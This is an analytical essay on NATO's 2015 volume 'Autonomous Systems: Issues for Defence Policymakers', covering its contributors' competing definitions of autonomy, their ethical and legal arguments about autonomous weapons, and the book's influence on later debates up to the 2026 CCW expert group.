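# NATO's "Autonomous Systems: Issues for Defence Policymakers" (2015)

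## Origins of the book, 2012 to 2015, and its definition of autonomy

*Autonomous Systems: Issues for Defence Policymakers* collects thirteen chapters on military machines that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. NATO's command for developing future capabilities, Headquarters Supreme Allied Commander Transformation in Norfolk, Virginia, published it in 2015. Andrew P. Williams, an analyst at that headquarters, edited it with Paul D. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. Scharre had worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon from 2008 to 2013 and then joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

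The book has four parts. In the two chapters of Part 1, the editors discuss what autonomy is. Part 2 covers ethics (Chris Mayer, who taught philosophy at West Point), international law (Roberta Arnold, a Swiss military magistrate, and Rebecca Crootof, then a doctoral student at Yale) and the lessons of driverless cars (James Anderson and John Matsumura of the RAND Corporation). Part 3 covers operational risk, with chapters on NATO's procedure for choosing targets (Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine with a law degree), how much autonomy a task calls for (Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez) and auditing a machine's decisions (Tom Keeley). Part 4 is the most technical, with four chapters on interaction design, optical sensors, mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and simulation. The book ends with a research agenda by NATO's chief scientist.

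Under a disclaimer at the front of the book, each author is responsible for their own chapter, and the opinions do not necessarily represent NATO's. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the book as alliance policy. The contributors also disagree with one another, including about what "autonomous" means.

### From the US directive to the book

The public argument over autonomous weapons dates largely from November 2012. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic released *Losing Humanity*, a report against "killer robots", and two days later, on 21 November, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the directive was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. Scharre had led the group that drafted the directive.

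The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It banned no weapons, but required designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the department did not define. Some uses needed only the ordinary procurement approvals. These included supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles, so long as they did not select people as targets. For any other use, two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve the project before development and again before fielding. The directive did not cover mines. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it.

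The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had 54 member organisations by February 2015 (Scharre and Horowitz, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2015). States took up autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that already covered blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. They held a first meeting of experts in May 2014 and a second in April 2015, where Scharre addressed the delegates.

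The book grew out of work on autonomous systems in the Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC), a programme of 19 nations, NATO and the European Union. The Norfolk headquarters led this work in 2013–14. The resulting policy guidance, *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (Kuptel and Williams, 2014), lists only seven nations as contributors: Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Poland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants ran five studies, on definitions, law, human factors and ethics, military operations, and technology. Williams's chapter comes from the definitional study, and Arnold's draws on the legal one, which Switzerland led.

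Three rules for attackers recur in the chapters on weapons. They come from the law of armed conflict, the international rules on the conduct of war, and Roorda sets them out briefly. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to take every feasible step to avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm.

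The other piece of law, Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, applies long before any attack. It obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Crootof counts 173 parties to the protocol and adds that many weapon-producing states outside it accept the same duty. Reviewers ask above all whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody could aim it at lawful targets alone or control its effects, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. A weapon that passes this review can still be used in an unlawful attack.

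### Scharre's three dimensions

Scharre begins by defining autonomy, in its simplest form, as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. He argues that people complicate this by using the word for three separate things.

One aspect of autonomy is the relationship between the human and the machine. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for a person before continuing. With a human "on the loop", the machine runs without waiting, but a supervisor can step in and stop it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene.

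People also use "autonomy" to describe how sophisticated a machine's decisions are. On this scale, "automatic" describes simple mechanical responses, such as those of a tripwire or an old thermostat, and "automated" describes more complex systems that follow rules, such as a programmable thermostat. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict directly from their code. Scharre's example is a robot that taught itself to walk. He sees no clear boundaries between these words and expects people to disagree about which one fits a given machine.

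The last dimension is function, the task the machine performs. Scharre compares a mine with a toaster. Both work by a simple mechanical switch, and both run with the human out of the loop once someone has set them. They are alike in their relationship to the human and in their sophistication, but the mine's function is to kill rather than to brown bread. Knowing that a machine is simple and unsupervised is therefore not enough to tell whether to worry about it.

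In his talk to the CCW delegates, which CNAS published as *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), Scharre went further and called the task the most important of the three dimensions. He also added a military comparison to that of the mine and the toaster. A homing missile and an autonomous weapon may be equally intelligent, but a person launches the missile at a specific target, while the autonomous weapon selects its own. An autonomous weapon doesn't need anything like a mind to do this, just as the chess computer Deep Blue played on its own without being self-aware.

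On this view, it makes no sense to ask when machines will reach "full autonomy", because a machine can be autonomous for some tasks and not for others. A self-driving car brakes and changes lanes by itself, but a passenger picks the destination. One has to ask, for each task, who or what performs it and what control a person still has over it.

The dimensions are logically independent, as Scharre says, since any position on one is compatible with any position on the others, but in practice they affect each other. In his example, at least 30 nations had or were developing defences against missiles and rockets that a human only supervises, because the attacks come too fast for people to respond to each one. The task largely determines the relationship between human and machine in these systems, so policy makers who want to set the degree of human control separately for each weapon will have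 little choice for some tasks.

### Williams on systems, automation and levels

Williams begins by distinguishing a platform from a system. A Predator drone is an unmanned platform because nobody is on board, but it belongs to a manned system that also includes the ground station, the communications links and a large crew. The word "system" can also apply at many scales, and Williams lists systems nested inside one another, from a microchip to a national defence system. Calling a system autonomous therefore says little unless the speaker defines its boundary. Any defence system, if defined broadly enough, includes people who exercise some control, so Williams thinks a completely autonomous system is impossible. He sees what others describe as rising autonomy as control moving from one part of the system to another, typically from the ground station to the aircraft.

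He does not quite keep to this. A page later he describes a very small uncrewed aircraft that chooses its own search pattern and destroys itself when its power runs out, and he calls it "completely autonomous" once it has its initial instructions. He would presumably reply that he has said the boundary lies around the aircraft alone, but that implies complete autonomy is possible if the boundary is narrow enough.

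Williams's second distinction is between automatic and autonomous processes. An automatic process follows fixed rules that turn a restricted set of inputs into a limited range of outputs, and the same inputs always give the same result. An autonomous process responds to changes in its surroundings, and the same inputs may give different results. Williams concedes that if engineers know the probability of each output, some kinds of algorithm might be called automatic but very complicated. He replies that a truly self-governing machine must learn and adapt, so its overall behaviour may be predictable while its individual actions are not. More importantly for policy, he also concedes that the difference between automatic and autonomous is "almost irrelevant" to deciding how much control people should have. Scharre's example of a mine shows that a fixed rule can do as much damage as a flexible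 one.

Engineers and officials had long tried to avoid such difficulties by defining numbered "levels of autonomy", partly to track whether defence programmes were meeting their goals. Williams sorts the resulting schemes into three kinds.

Linear scales rank machines from least to most autonomous. The best known, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, has ten levels. Edwards, in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, an article for the Royal Air Force's journal, traces it to a 1978 study by Sheridan and Verplanck. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves; at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto; at level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human, and Edwards remarks that no armed force would want its machines to do this. Williams grants that such a scale gives policymakers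 a reasonable first idea of the subject, but objects that it is ambiguous, has no empirical basis and refers to no particular function. The numbers also show only the order of the levels, so a machine at level 6 cannot be said to be twice as autonomous as one at level 3.

Multi-dimensional scales give a machine several scores. Ryan Proud and two colleagues built one for NASA in 2003, with eight levels for each of four activities: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. These activities come from the US Air Force officer John Boyd, who described combat as a repeating loop of the four. At level 3 for acting, the computer carries out a decision once a human has approved it. At level 8, it acts with no human interaction allowed. Williams thinks such scales are useful in engineering, for instance for weighing costs against benefits. But he objects that the level depends on how one happens to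 divide up the functions, and that nobody knows how to treat a machine that scores high on one activity and low on another.

Each of the four activities can be at any of eight levels, so a machine's profile is a list of four numbers, and there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible profiles. The phrase "a level 5 machine" has a plain meaning only if all four numbers are the same, which is true of just eight profiles. Averaging the numbers doesn't help, because they only show the order of the levels.

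Williams calculates the number of possible profiles as the number of ways to choose d items from l × d, where d is the number of dimensions and l the number of levels. For this scale, that means choosing 4 cells from a table of 32, which gives 35,960. This figure is too high because it includes choices that put two levels on one activity and none on another, such as a machine that observes at both level 2 and level 7 and has no level for acting. The error doesn't weaken his argument, since 4,096 profiles are already far too many for one number to summarise. Proud's team intended designers to set a level for each function of a spacecraft separately, and used that way, the scale comes close to what Williams recommends.

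Contextual scales measure autonomy against conditions outside the machine. In the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessors break a mission into sub-tasks, score each for mission complexity, environmental difficulty and the human's part in it, and combine the scores into a weighted average for the whole mission. Williams does not criticise the framework in detail himself, but cites the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. In 2012 its task force reviewed many studies of levels of autonomy, including the NIST framework, and found them unhelpful to designers. It objected that the studies concentrated on the computer and neglected its collaboration with the operator, and that a system could occupy more than one level at once at any stage of a mission. The board wanted designers to decide instead which cognitive tasks to assign to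 the human and which to the computer in each phase. Williams still shares the idea behind the NIST framework, that autonomy exists only in relation to a context, and writes that it is not a property like colour or mass.

### The definition and how the chapters use it

Before proposing a definition, Williams listed what an autonomous agent does. It has goals, senses itself and its surroundings, interprets the information, reasons about it, decides, evaluates the consequences and adapts. Experts at an MCDC workshop discussed the list at length but could not agree on how best to describe an autonomous system's characteristics. One problem was that a definition based on the list would fit an insect as well as a machine, and computer scientists at the workshops suggested that the definition refer to the machine's programming.

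Williams settles on a definition of "autonomous functioning in a system", in wording that Kuptel and Williams first published in October 2014. This is the ability of a system, platform or piece of software to complete a task without human intervention, through behaviours that arise when its programming interacts with the outside world. Those behaviours may include reasoning and problem solving, adapting to unexpected situations, self-direction and learning. Design trade-offs, the mission, the environment, and law or policy determine which functions are autonomous and how far people can direct or cancel them. An automated function also needs no human intervention, but it works with fixed inputs, rules and outputs and is largely predictable.

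Williams prefers to call a particular machine a "system with autonomous functions". The term "autonomous system" leaves open which of perhaps millions of functions the speaker means, and it draws attention away from the question he thinks matters most, how much control people can and should have. It also singles out one feature among many, as if people still called vehicles "radio-enabled". He gives the example of a reconnaissance aircraft whose designers have made flight, target selection and data processing autonomous. This description tells the reader what the machine does by itself and implies that people do the rest, and it applies whether or not a pilot is on board. Williams would like to drop "autonomous system" from the language altogether but considers this impractical, and the book's own title uses the term.

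This is sound advice on how to write, but the definition works less well as a test for sorting real weapons, partly because of how it is drafted. In the definition, the behaviours "may include" reasoning, adaptation and the rest, but in a table of explanations a page later, Williams adds that autonomous behaviour must include at least one of them. From this stricter reading he concludes that most defence systems labelled "autonomous" are really automatic. Edwards had reached much the same view from the word's Greek root, "self-governing", and preferred "highly automated". A mine that explodes under a vehicle meets Scharre's simplest definition, which has no such requirement.

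Crootof adopts Williams's definition but reaches different conclusions about which weapons are autonomous. She quotes its opening sentence, which does not mention adaptation, and excludes weapons whose functions are merely automated, such as a landmine with a tripwire. The weapons she counts as autonomous include the Israeli Harpy, which loiters over a wide area until it detects an enemy radar and dives into it, and a type of sea mine that releases a torpedo when a ship passes. The torpedo mine does not clearly display any of Williams's behaviours. Homing on a ship might count as adaptation, but then the homing weapons that armed forces have used for over 70 years would also be autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz had warned that a definition which captures wide swathes of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong".

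The Harpy is a better candidate. Scharre lists it among a handful of weapons that already select and engage specific targets on their own. He includes it because it performs that function, but Crootof's definition doesn't specify which function must be autonomous. She defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon system that employs autonomous functioning, so a vehicle that drives itself could qualify even if a soldier fires its gun by remote control.

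| Source | What makes a machine or weapon autonomous | Tripwire mine | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre's simplest definition | It performs a task without human input | Yes | Yes |
| Williams, strict reading | It needs no human intervention and shows at least one adaptive or reasoning behaviour | No | Doubtful |
| Crootof | It has some function that is autonomous and not merely automated | No | Yes |
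| 2012 US directive | It selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Outside its scope | Yes |

Armed forces in 2015 had few or no autonomous weapons under Williams's strict definition, but had been using them for years under Crootof's, and her legal argument relies on that record of use. Roorda proposes not calling any weapon or system "autonomous". Arnold writes of "systems with autonomous capabilities" and maintains that a human is always somewhere in the loop, counting the person who programmed the machine beforehand. Scharre would describe the human as out of the loop for the same machine.

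## What the 2015 chapters say about ethics and law

Mayer, the West Point philosopher, adopts the MCDC definition of autonomy and asks whether a state should use machines that fit it. He assumes throughout that the technology will perform as its supporters expect, and adds that they will have more to prove if it doesn't. This assumption lets him discuss the ethics separately from the engineering, although much of the dispute in 2015 was about the engineering.

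### A duty to use the machines

Mayer starts from a state's duty to protect its citizens. Soldiers accept danger but keep their rights, and Mayer follows the philosopher Brian Orend in holding that a state owes them serious training and equipment that works. Foreign civilians have claims too, and Mayer's ethical limits on harming them closely match the legal rules of distinction and proportionality. Michael Walzer, a leading theorist of just war, argues that soldiers should minimize unintended harm to civilians even at extra risk to themselves.

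Mayer concludes from this that if autonomous systems would let a state carry out a kind of mission with significantly less risk to its soldiers and no more risk to civilians, the state must develop and use them unless the cost is prohibitive. He sees a similar duty where machines would do the job as well and as cheaply as people while measurably reducing harm to civilians. He thinks they might, because they don't tire, fear for their lives or avenge dead comrades.

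His example is a base in a combat zone, where soldiers patrolling the perimeter routinely face attack. If a machine could patrol as effectively and shoot intruders, at a reasonable cost, a state that kept sending soldiers would be exposing them to unnecessary harm.

The general claim is hard to reject because its conditions already include most of what critics doubt. The example is weaker. It covers effectiveness and cost but leaves out civilians, and someone who approaches a base at night may be a farmer, or a deserter who wants to surrender. It also compares the machine only with a human patrol. A remotely controlled gun would take soldiers off the perimeter too, and a person would still decide whether to fire. Mayer notes that autonomy has advantages over remote control where communications fail or operators are scarce, but communications should be easier to protect at a fixed base than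 almost anywhere else. The duty to protect soldiers is therefore a reason to get them out of danger, but letting the machine decide when to shoot needs a further argument. Kuptel and Williams left cost savings off their list of autonomy's benefits because they found very little rigorous analysis to support them.

### The objections Mayer reports

Mayer quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who argued that no robot had the skills to tell combatants from innocents, and that no sensor or computation could judge proportionality. Mayer answers that a machine should pose no more risk to civilians than human soldiers do, and ideally less. Testers can apply that standard to distinction by counting how often the machine and the soldiers misidentify people. Proportionality is harder to test because counting errors would require an agreed right answer. Crootof describes the commander's proportionality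 judgment as a subjective weighing of probabilities that nobody can quantify or compare.

A hacker could also steer a driverless supply truck into a crowd. People supervise such a truck less closely than a remotely operated one, so they might take longer to notice. Constant supervision would help, but Mayer points out that the extra communications link would give hackers another way in, and that the supervisors would use up much of the saving in personnel.

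Mayer cites an accident in October 2007 to show the danger of giving a machine the ability to fire. A "semi-autonomous" South African anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14, or 15 according to South African reports. The defence minister told parliament that technicians had just repaired the gun (Mail & Guardian, *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs*, 2007). Mayer relies on a magazine article published six days after the accident, but the official inquiry reported in January 2008. It found that a mechanical part connected to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken (Semono, *Lekota*, 2008). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a similar failure in another country. The military and police investigations ruled out software and human negligence (Engelbrecht, *Software acquitted*,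 2008), but Richard Young, a defence IT expert, insisted that somebody had been negligent and believed that the stops that should have kept the gun from swinging too far were missing. On either account the gun had not selected a target, so the accident is poor evidence about delegating that choice, though it does show how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible when a complicated weapon kills the wrong people.

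Some objections would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Lamber Royakkers and Rinie van Est argue that people who fight from a distance become morally disengaged, and Mayer adds that leaders who risk fewer of their own troops may go to war more readily. The philosopher Shannon Vallor doubts that a robot could "have" a country to serve, and fears that armed robots would displace the ideal of selfless service that underlies military ethics. Soldiers might also lose the ability to do the dangerous jobs themselves, and an enemy that can no longer kill soldiers may kill civilians instead.

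This last objection bears on Mayer's conditional duty, although he does not make the connection. The duty holds only if the machines add no risk for civilians. If that includes risk from the enemy's response, even a machine with perfect aim could fail the condition.

### Whether a machine "decides" to kill

Mayer thinks the most significant objection is that only a human may decide to kill a human. He reports several grounds for it. People may kill in self-defence, a right that machines don't have. Soldiers kill as agents of their state, and it is difficult to see how anything other than a human could be such an agent. Only humans have both the reason and the emotions to judge whether a life is worth taking.

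Supporters reply that the machine doesn't decide anything, because people choose where to send it and program its target criteria. They say the people who direct it are responsible for what it does. Roorda's chapter on targeting likewise treats the law as governing the human decision to attack.

The appeal to self-defence proves little by itself, since a rifle has no right of self-defence either. It matters only if the machine has taken over the soldier's role, which supporters deny. Mayer offers a better approach by dividing the "decision" into parts. A weapon may search for possible targets. It may select one, which involves judging whether the target is legitimate and whether nearby civilians rule out an attack. It may also choose which rules of engagement apply, for example as it moves from open country into a town. The supporters' reply works well for a weapon that hunts enemy radars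 in an area that a commander has checked for civilians, but badly for a machine that enters a town and picks new rules for itself, because no person has assessed the situation in which it fires.

Mayer doesn't settle the matter, and his six recommendations mostly concern how to conduct the debate:

1. Supporters and opponents should agree on what autonomy can realistically offer, including any savings.
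2. Governments should be as open as possible about the results of testing and use.
3. Both sides should define terms such as autonomy, agency and intention.
4. Policymakers should explain whether these systems "decide" to engage a target, and how they differ from other long-range weapons.
5. They should discuss whether a soldier's responsibility for accidental harm changes when the system is autonomous.
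6. They should identify the ethical trade-offs openly as these become clearer.

A state could follow all six and still field any weapon it liked. Kuptel and Williams gave more concrete advice, telling developers and users to consider building in constraints against illegal use and to require higher-level approval for certain tasks.

### Arnold on the responsibility of states

Supporters who say that people make the decisions also assume that somebody will answer for the result. Arnold examines when a state must answer for it. She uses the general rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers. Under these rules, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

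A state acts through its organs, such as its ministries, courts and army, and their conduct counts as its own. The rule for armed forces is stricter: under a 1907 Hague convention and Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything members of its forces do, whether or not they are acting in an official capacity. Nobody has to prove that any individual was at fault. Because the people who program and deploy an autonomous system work for the state, Arnold concludes that the system's autonomy doesn't affect whether its actions are attributed to the state.

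Arnold argues that a state cannot excuse a malfunction as *force majeure* if its own negligence or recklessness caused the harm. *Force majeure* is an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. The International Law Commission's text contains a further exception that supports her argument, though she doesn't mention it. The defence also fails if the state assumed the risk of the situation arising, and a government that fields a weapon knowing that it will sometimes behave unpredictably has arguably done so.

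Arnold's treatment of a machine that "disobeys" is less convincing. She applies Article 7, under which an organ's conduct remains the state's even when the organ exceeds its authority or ignores instructions. But organs are people and public bodies, and a weapon is neither. A gun that turns and fires on its own side has no authority to exceed. Its conduct has to be attributed to the state through the people who tested, approved and launched it. Those people do belong to organs of the state, so the state is usually still responsible, as Arnold concludes.

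Once attribution depends on those people, however, the question is whether they broke any rule. Arnold deliberately leaves aside which obligations the use of a machine might breach. Suppose a carefully tested weapon kills civilians through a fault nobody could have foreseen. The rule of proportionality concerns the harm an attacker should expect, so the launch may not have violated it. If no other rule was broken, the state has committed no wrongful act, even if the launch is clearly attributable to it.

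Crootof agrees that, as the law stands, states will probably be responsible for what their autonomous weapons do. But she warns that machines with enough autonomy may come to resemble private actors, whose actions might not be directly attributable to the state. Her prediction differs from Arnold's because she compares the machine to a private individual, while he compares it to an official. Neither comparison is needed as long as the law treats the machine as a thing. Even if the machine were treated like a private individual, a state would not easily escape responsibility, because under Article 8 it is responsible for the acts of private persons who follow its instructions or act under its direction or control.

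Arnold sees no current need for a special treaty on attribution, and she is probably right about that. She expects the practical difficulty to be finding an effective remedy. Only another state can bring a claim under these rules, so individual victims must rely on human rights law or criminal law. Crootof adds that national courts usually grant foreign states immunity from civil suits over human rights abuses committed abroad. Arnold answers that victims of any weapon face the same problem.

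### The accountability gap

Arnold notes that people who speak of an "accountability gap" are talking about individuals rather than states. *Mind the Gap* (2015), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard's human rights clinic and released shortly before that April's UN meeting, argues at length that the gap exists but concedes that state responsibility would be relatively easy to assign.

A crime requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. A machine could perform the act, for instance by shooting a surrendering soldier, but it could not have the intent, and punishing it would be pointless. A person who deployed the machine in order to kill civilians would be guilty, but generally not if they deployed it in good faith, without foreseeing what it would do.

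Prosecutors might turn instead to command responsibility, which makes superiors criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot commit a crime, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. It adds that the commander may have had no warning, and that the machine may act too fast for anyone to stop it. Civil suits also look unlikely to succeed. In the United States, the military is immune from suits over wartime combat, and so are contractors who followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead it. A no-fault scheme could compensate victims, but Human Rights Watch objects that it would neither deter nor condemn anyone.

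Kuptel and Williams conclude that existing criminal law appears adequate, since commanders remain responsible for crimes that they commit or order using a machine, or fail to prevent. In their pages on ethics, they accept that responsibility for a malfunction will be harder to determine with autonomous systems than with traditional ones, but they don't reconcile this with their conclusion about the law.

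One could reply to the argument from command responsibility that a machine is a weapon, not a subordinate. Human Rights Watch answers that the result is the same, because an operator who did not foresee the deaths still lacks criminal intent. This is the stronger part of its case, although it also applies to ordinary weapons, as the South African accident suggests. The difference is that until now a human has always chosen the target, and a court can try that person.

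The size of the gap would depend partly on what counts as a warning. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful attack would put commanders on notice about every robot with the same programming, and leaves the question open. If courts decided that it would, the gap would shrink after the first incident. One robot's behavior is better evidence of how another robot with identical software will behave than one soldier's crime is of how another soldier will.

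Crootof expects the responsible person to be sometimes the operator, sometimes the programmer and sometimes the manufacturer, but she does not claim to have closed the gap. She suggests that national legal systems should try different approaches before states adopt the successful ones internationally. That would leave the early cases to national law, where Human Rights Watch had found some of the most serious obstacles.

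### Law beyond the law of armed conflict

Crootof mainly complains that writers on autonomous weapons had looked almost entirely at the law of armed conflict. An Article 36 review has to consider every international rule that binds the state, and she describes several that reviewers could miss.

Human rights law matters most when a state uses force outside an armed conflict, as in policing. Kuptel and Williams explain that under the law of armed conflict, soldiers may attack people because they are enemy combatants. Human rights law permits lethal force only in response to what a person is doing, and only when it is necessary to protect life, proportionate to the threat and a last resort. The machine guarding Mayer's base would therefore need quite different abilities if the army moved it to a peacetime border. Lawyers disagree about whether the law of armed conflict replaces human rights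 law during a conflict or applies alongside it, and Crootof advises states to decide their position before they deploy autonomous weapons.

A foreign ship may pass through a state's territorial waters only if it does not threaten force or gather information to the detriment of that state's defence. An armed vessel without a crew would have to respect these limits by itself. Crootof considers whether such vessels could be warships, which would give them immunity from other states' jurisdiction and the right to seize pirates. That is doubtful, because the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a commanding officer and a crew.

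The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars weapons of mass destruction from orbit and weapons tests on the Moon, but it does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. It also makes a state liable to other parties for damage its space objects cause, which Crootof reads as covering malfunctions as well as intended damage. A similar liability rule would help with the case Arnold's analysis leaves open, where a weapon kills people and nobody has broken a rule, though Human Rights Watch would still object that compensation is not the same as accountability.

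### Regulation or a ban

Crootof argues that autonomous weapons are not unlawful as a class. She concedes that they generally cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, but argues that armed forces already use them lawfully where few civilians are present, as in the Korean demilitarised zone.

This record helps her case less than it seems to, because Human Rights Watch does not want to ban most of these weapons. It classes Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships against incoming missiles, as a precursor to fully autonomous weapons, which it says do not yet exist. It also excludes any machine whose individual strikes a human can effectively review and veto. The safe use of a ship's missile defences shows that location can make a weapon lawful, but it provides little evidence about a machine that hunts people on land without supervision.

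Human Rights Watch's best reply is that a weapon accepted for limited use may later be used more widely. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert. Even generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas, and in 2008 states adopted a treaty banning them. Human Rights Watch expects the same of autonomous weapons. States that owned them would be tempted to use them more widely in an emergency, and repressive governments or armed groups could acquire them and remove any built-in limits. The organisation also argues that machines lack the compassion that restrains soldiers from killing civilians, and that they cannot respect the dignity of the people they kill. Both arguments would hold even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

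Crootof suggests that codes of conduct may be better than a treaty for the near future, because nobody yet fully understands the risks and benefits. Technical experts can write codes for specific problems and revise them easily. One institute, for example, had updated its guidelines on self-replicating nanotechnology six times. Codes don't bind states, but over time they can shape customary law, which is binding.

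A code that experts can revise is useful if the main danger is ignorance about the technology. It offers little protection against a government that knows the limits and ignores them in an emergency, which is the danger Human Rights Watch describes. A ban might also fail in an emergency, but Human Rights Watch argues that it would be easier to enforce than limits on use, and that the stigma would influence even states that did not join. The cluster munitions case supports its view that armies stretch limits on use, but is weaker evidence that a ban would hold among the states that most want the weapon.

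## The book's ideas in the autonomous-weapons debate, 2015 to 2026

The book had one clear influence on later research, and some of its authors continued their arguments in other publications. Several official policies also resemble parts of it, but that is weak evidence of influence, because much of its content was already in circulation by 2015 and governments rarely credit the writing behind their policies.

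### Citations and the authors' later work

The book's clear influence on the debate is through its definition of autonomy. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. They credit Williams's chapter as the basis for this definition, but leave out his list of adaptive and reasoning behaviours so that their dataset of 381 systems can include both old missile defences and newer loitering weapons.

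Boulanin and Verbruggen also set out Scharre's three dimensions of autonomy. The book was only partly responsible for spreading these, because Scharre had published them with Horowitz in February 2015 and presented them to the CCW delegates that April. He used them again in *Army of None* (2018), his book for general readers.

Beyond SIPRI, there are few recorded citations of the NATO volume, and later writers can easily find its contributors' ideas elsewhere. When Sari (2026) compared definitions of autonomous weapons, for example, he cited Crootof's 2015 article in the *Cardozo Law Review*. Her NATO chapter had left open which function has to be autonomous. In the article she settles this by defining an autonomous weapon system by its capacity to select and engage targets independently. In *War Torts* (2016), she returned to the accountability gap and proposed holding states responsible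 for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by their autonomous weapons, even where no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly.

### Autonomy as a property of functions

Boulanin and Verbruggen sorted autonomous functions into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and self-monitoring. They recommended that diplomats discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of treating autonomous weapons as a single category. Their recommendation is close to Williams's advice on wording, and they cite him, so he probably had some influence on it.

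The book is harder to credit with the official definitions that followed. In 2014, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was already writing about autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. The 2012 US directive had also defined autonomous weapons by what they do. The Pentagon's revision of 25 January 2023 kept that definition almost unchanged, but replaced "human operator" with "operator". Sari notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might seem. Horowitz, who had no chapter in the book, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision. Any influence Scharre's thinking had on the 2023 text could have come through the 2012 directive or through Horowitz, without anyone consulting the book.

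At the CCW, a Group of Governmental Experts has done the detailed work on autonomous weapons since 2017. It has spent much of its time on definitions. Much of the debate at its August 2024 session concerned terminology, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. By 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, was describing a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components" that together can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported from a January briefing that "functionally" and "identify" were among the changes to the definition. The ICRC (2026) called the July draft of the definition workable and urged states not to narrow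 it.

This wording avoids two of the problems in the 2015 chapters. Only attack functions count, so a weapon is not autonomous just because it can drive itself. The wording also states the system's boundary, as Williams had asked, by including the weapon and its components but not the operator. There is no evidence that the drafters took this from him.

A harder problem is that the same weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how soldiers use it. The US delegation (2020) asked CCW members to consider a missile that can recognise, select and engage tanks. If an operator picks out one tank and fires, the US military classes the missile as semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the missile to loiter over an area and find a tank by itself, the military classes it as autonomous.

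Shortly before the experts adopted their report in September 2026, in den Bosch said he understood the words "is capable of" to govern the whole definition, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He also said the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. On that reading, the tank missile is an autonomous weapon regardless of how it is fired. But he also distinguished two ways of setting targets. Personnel might pick out a specific group themselves, such as a particular formation, or give the system a category of targets and let it choose among them. He said the second way does not take a system outside the definition, which suggests that the first does. If so, a missile with both modes, fired at one chosen tank, would meet the definition because of what it can do but fall outside it because of how it was used.

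In den Bosch asked delegations to read the sentences together, but that doesn't settle which consideration prevails. Two governments could accept the paragraph in good faith and still classify the same missile differently. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", fits this situation.

### Control before the attack or during it

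Roorda's chapter in the book concerns NATO's targeting procedure, in which personnel choose targets, match weapons to them, approve attacks and assess the results. He argued that people control a weapon throughout this procedure, not only when it fires. Merel Ekelhof, another Dutch researcher, developed this argument in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) and *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), and later at the UN's disarmament research institute. She objected that diplomats pictured one operator facing one machine, when in practice many people share the decisions. A fighter pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud, using coordinates supplied by planners, without seeing the target. If control requires whoever releases a weapon to verify the target personally, that pilot lacks it, although nobody calls the bomb autonomous.

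Ekelhof and Roorda both started from NATO's targeting doctrine, so the similarity of their arguments does not by itself show that she took hers from him.

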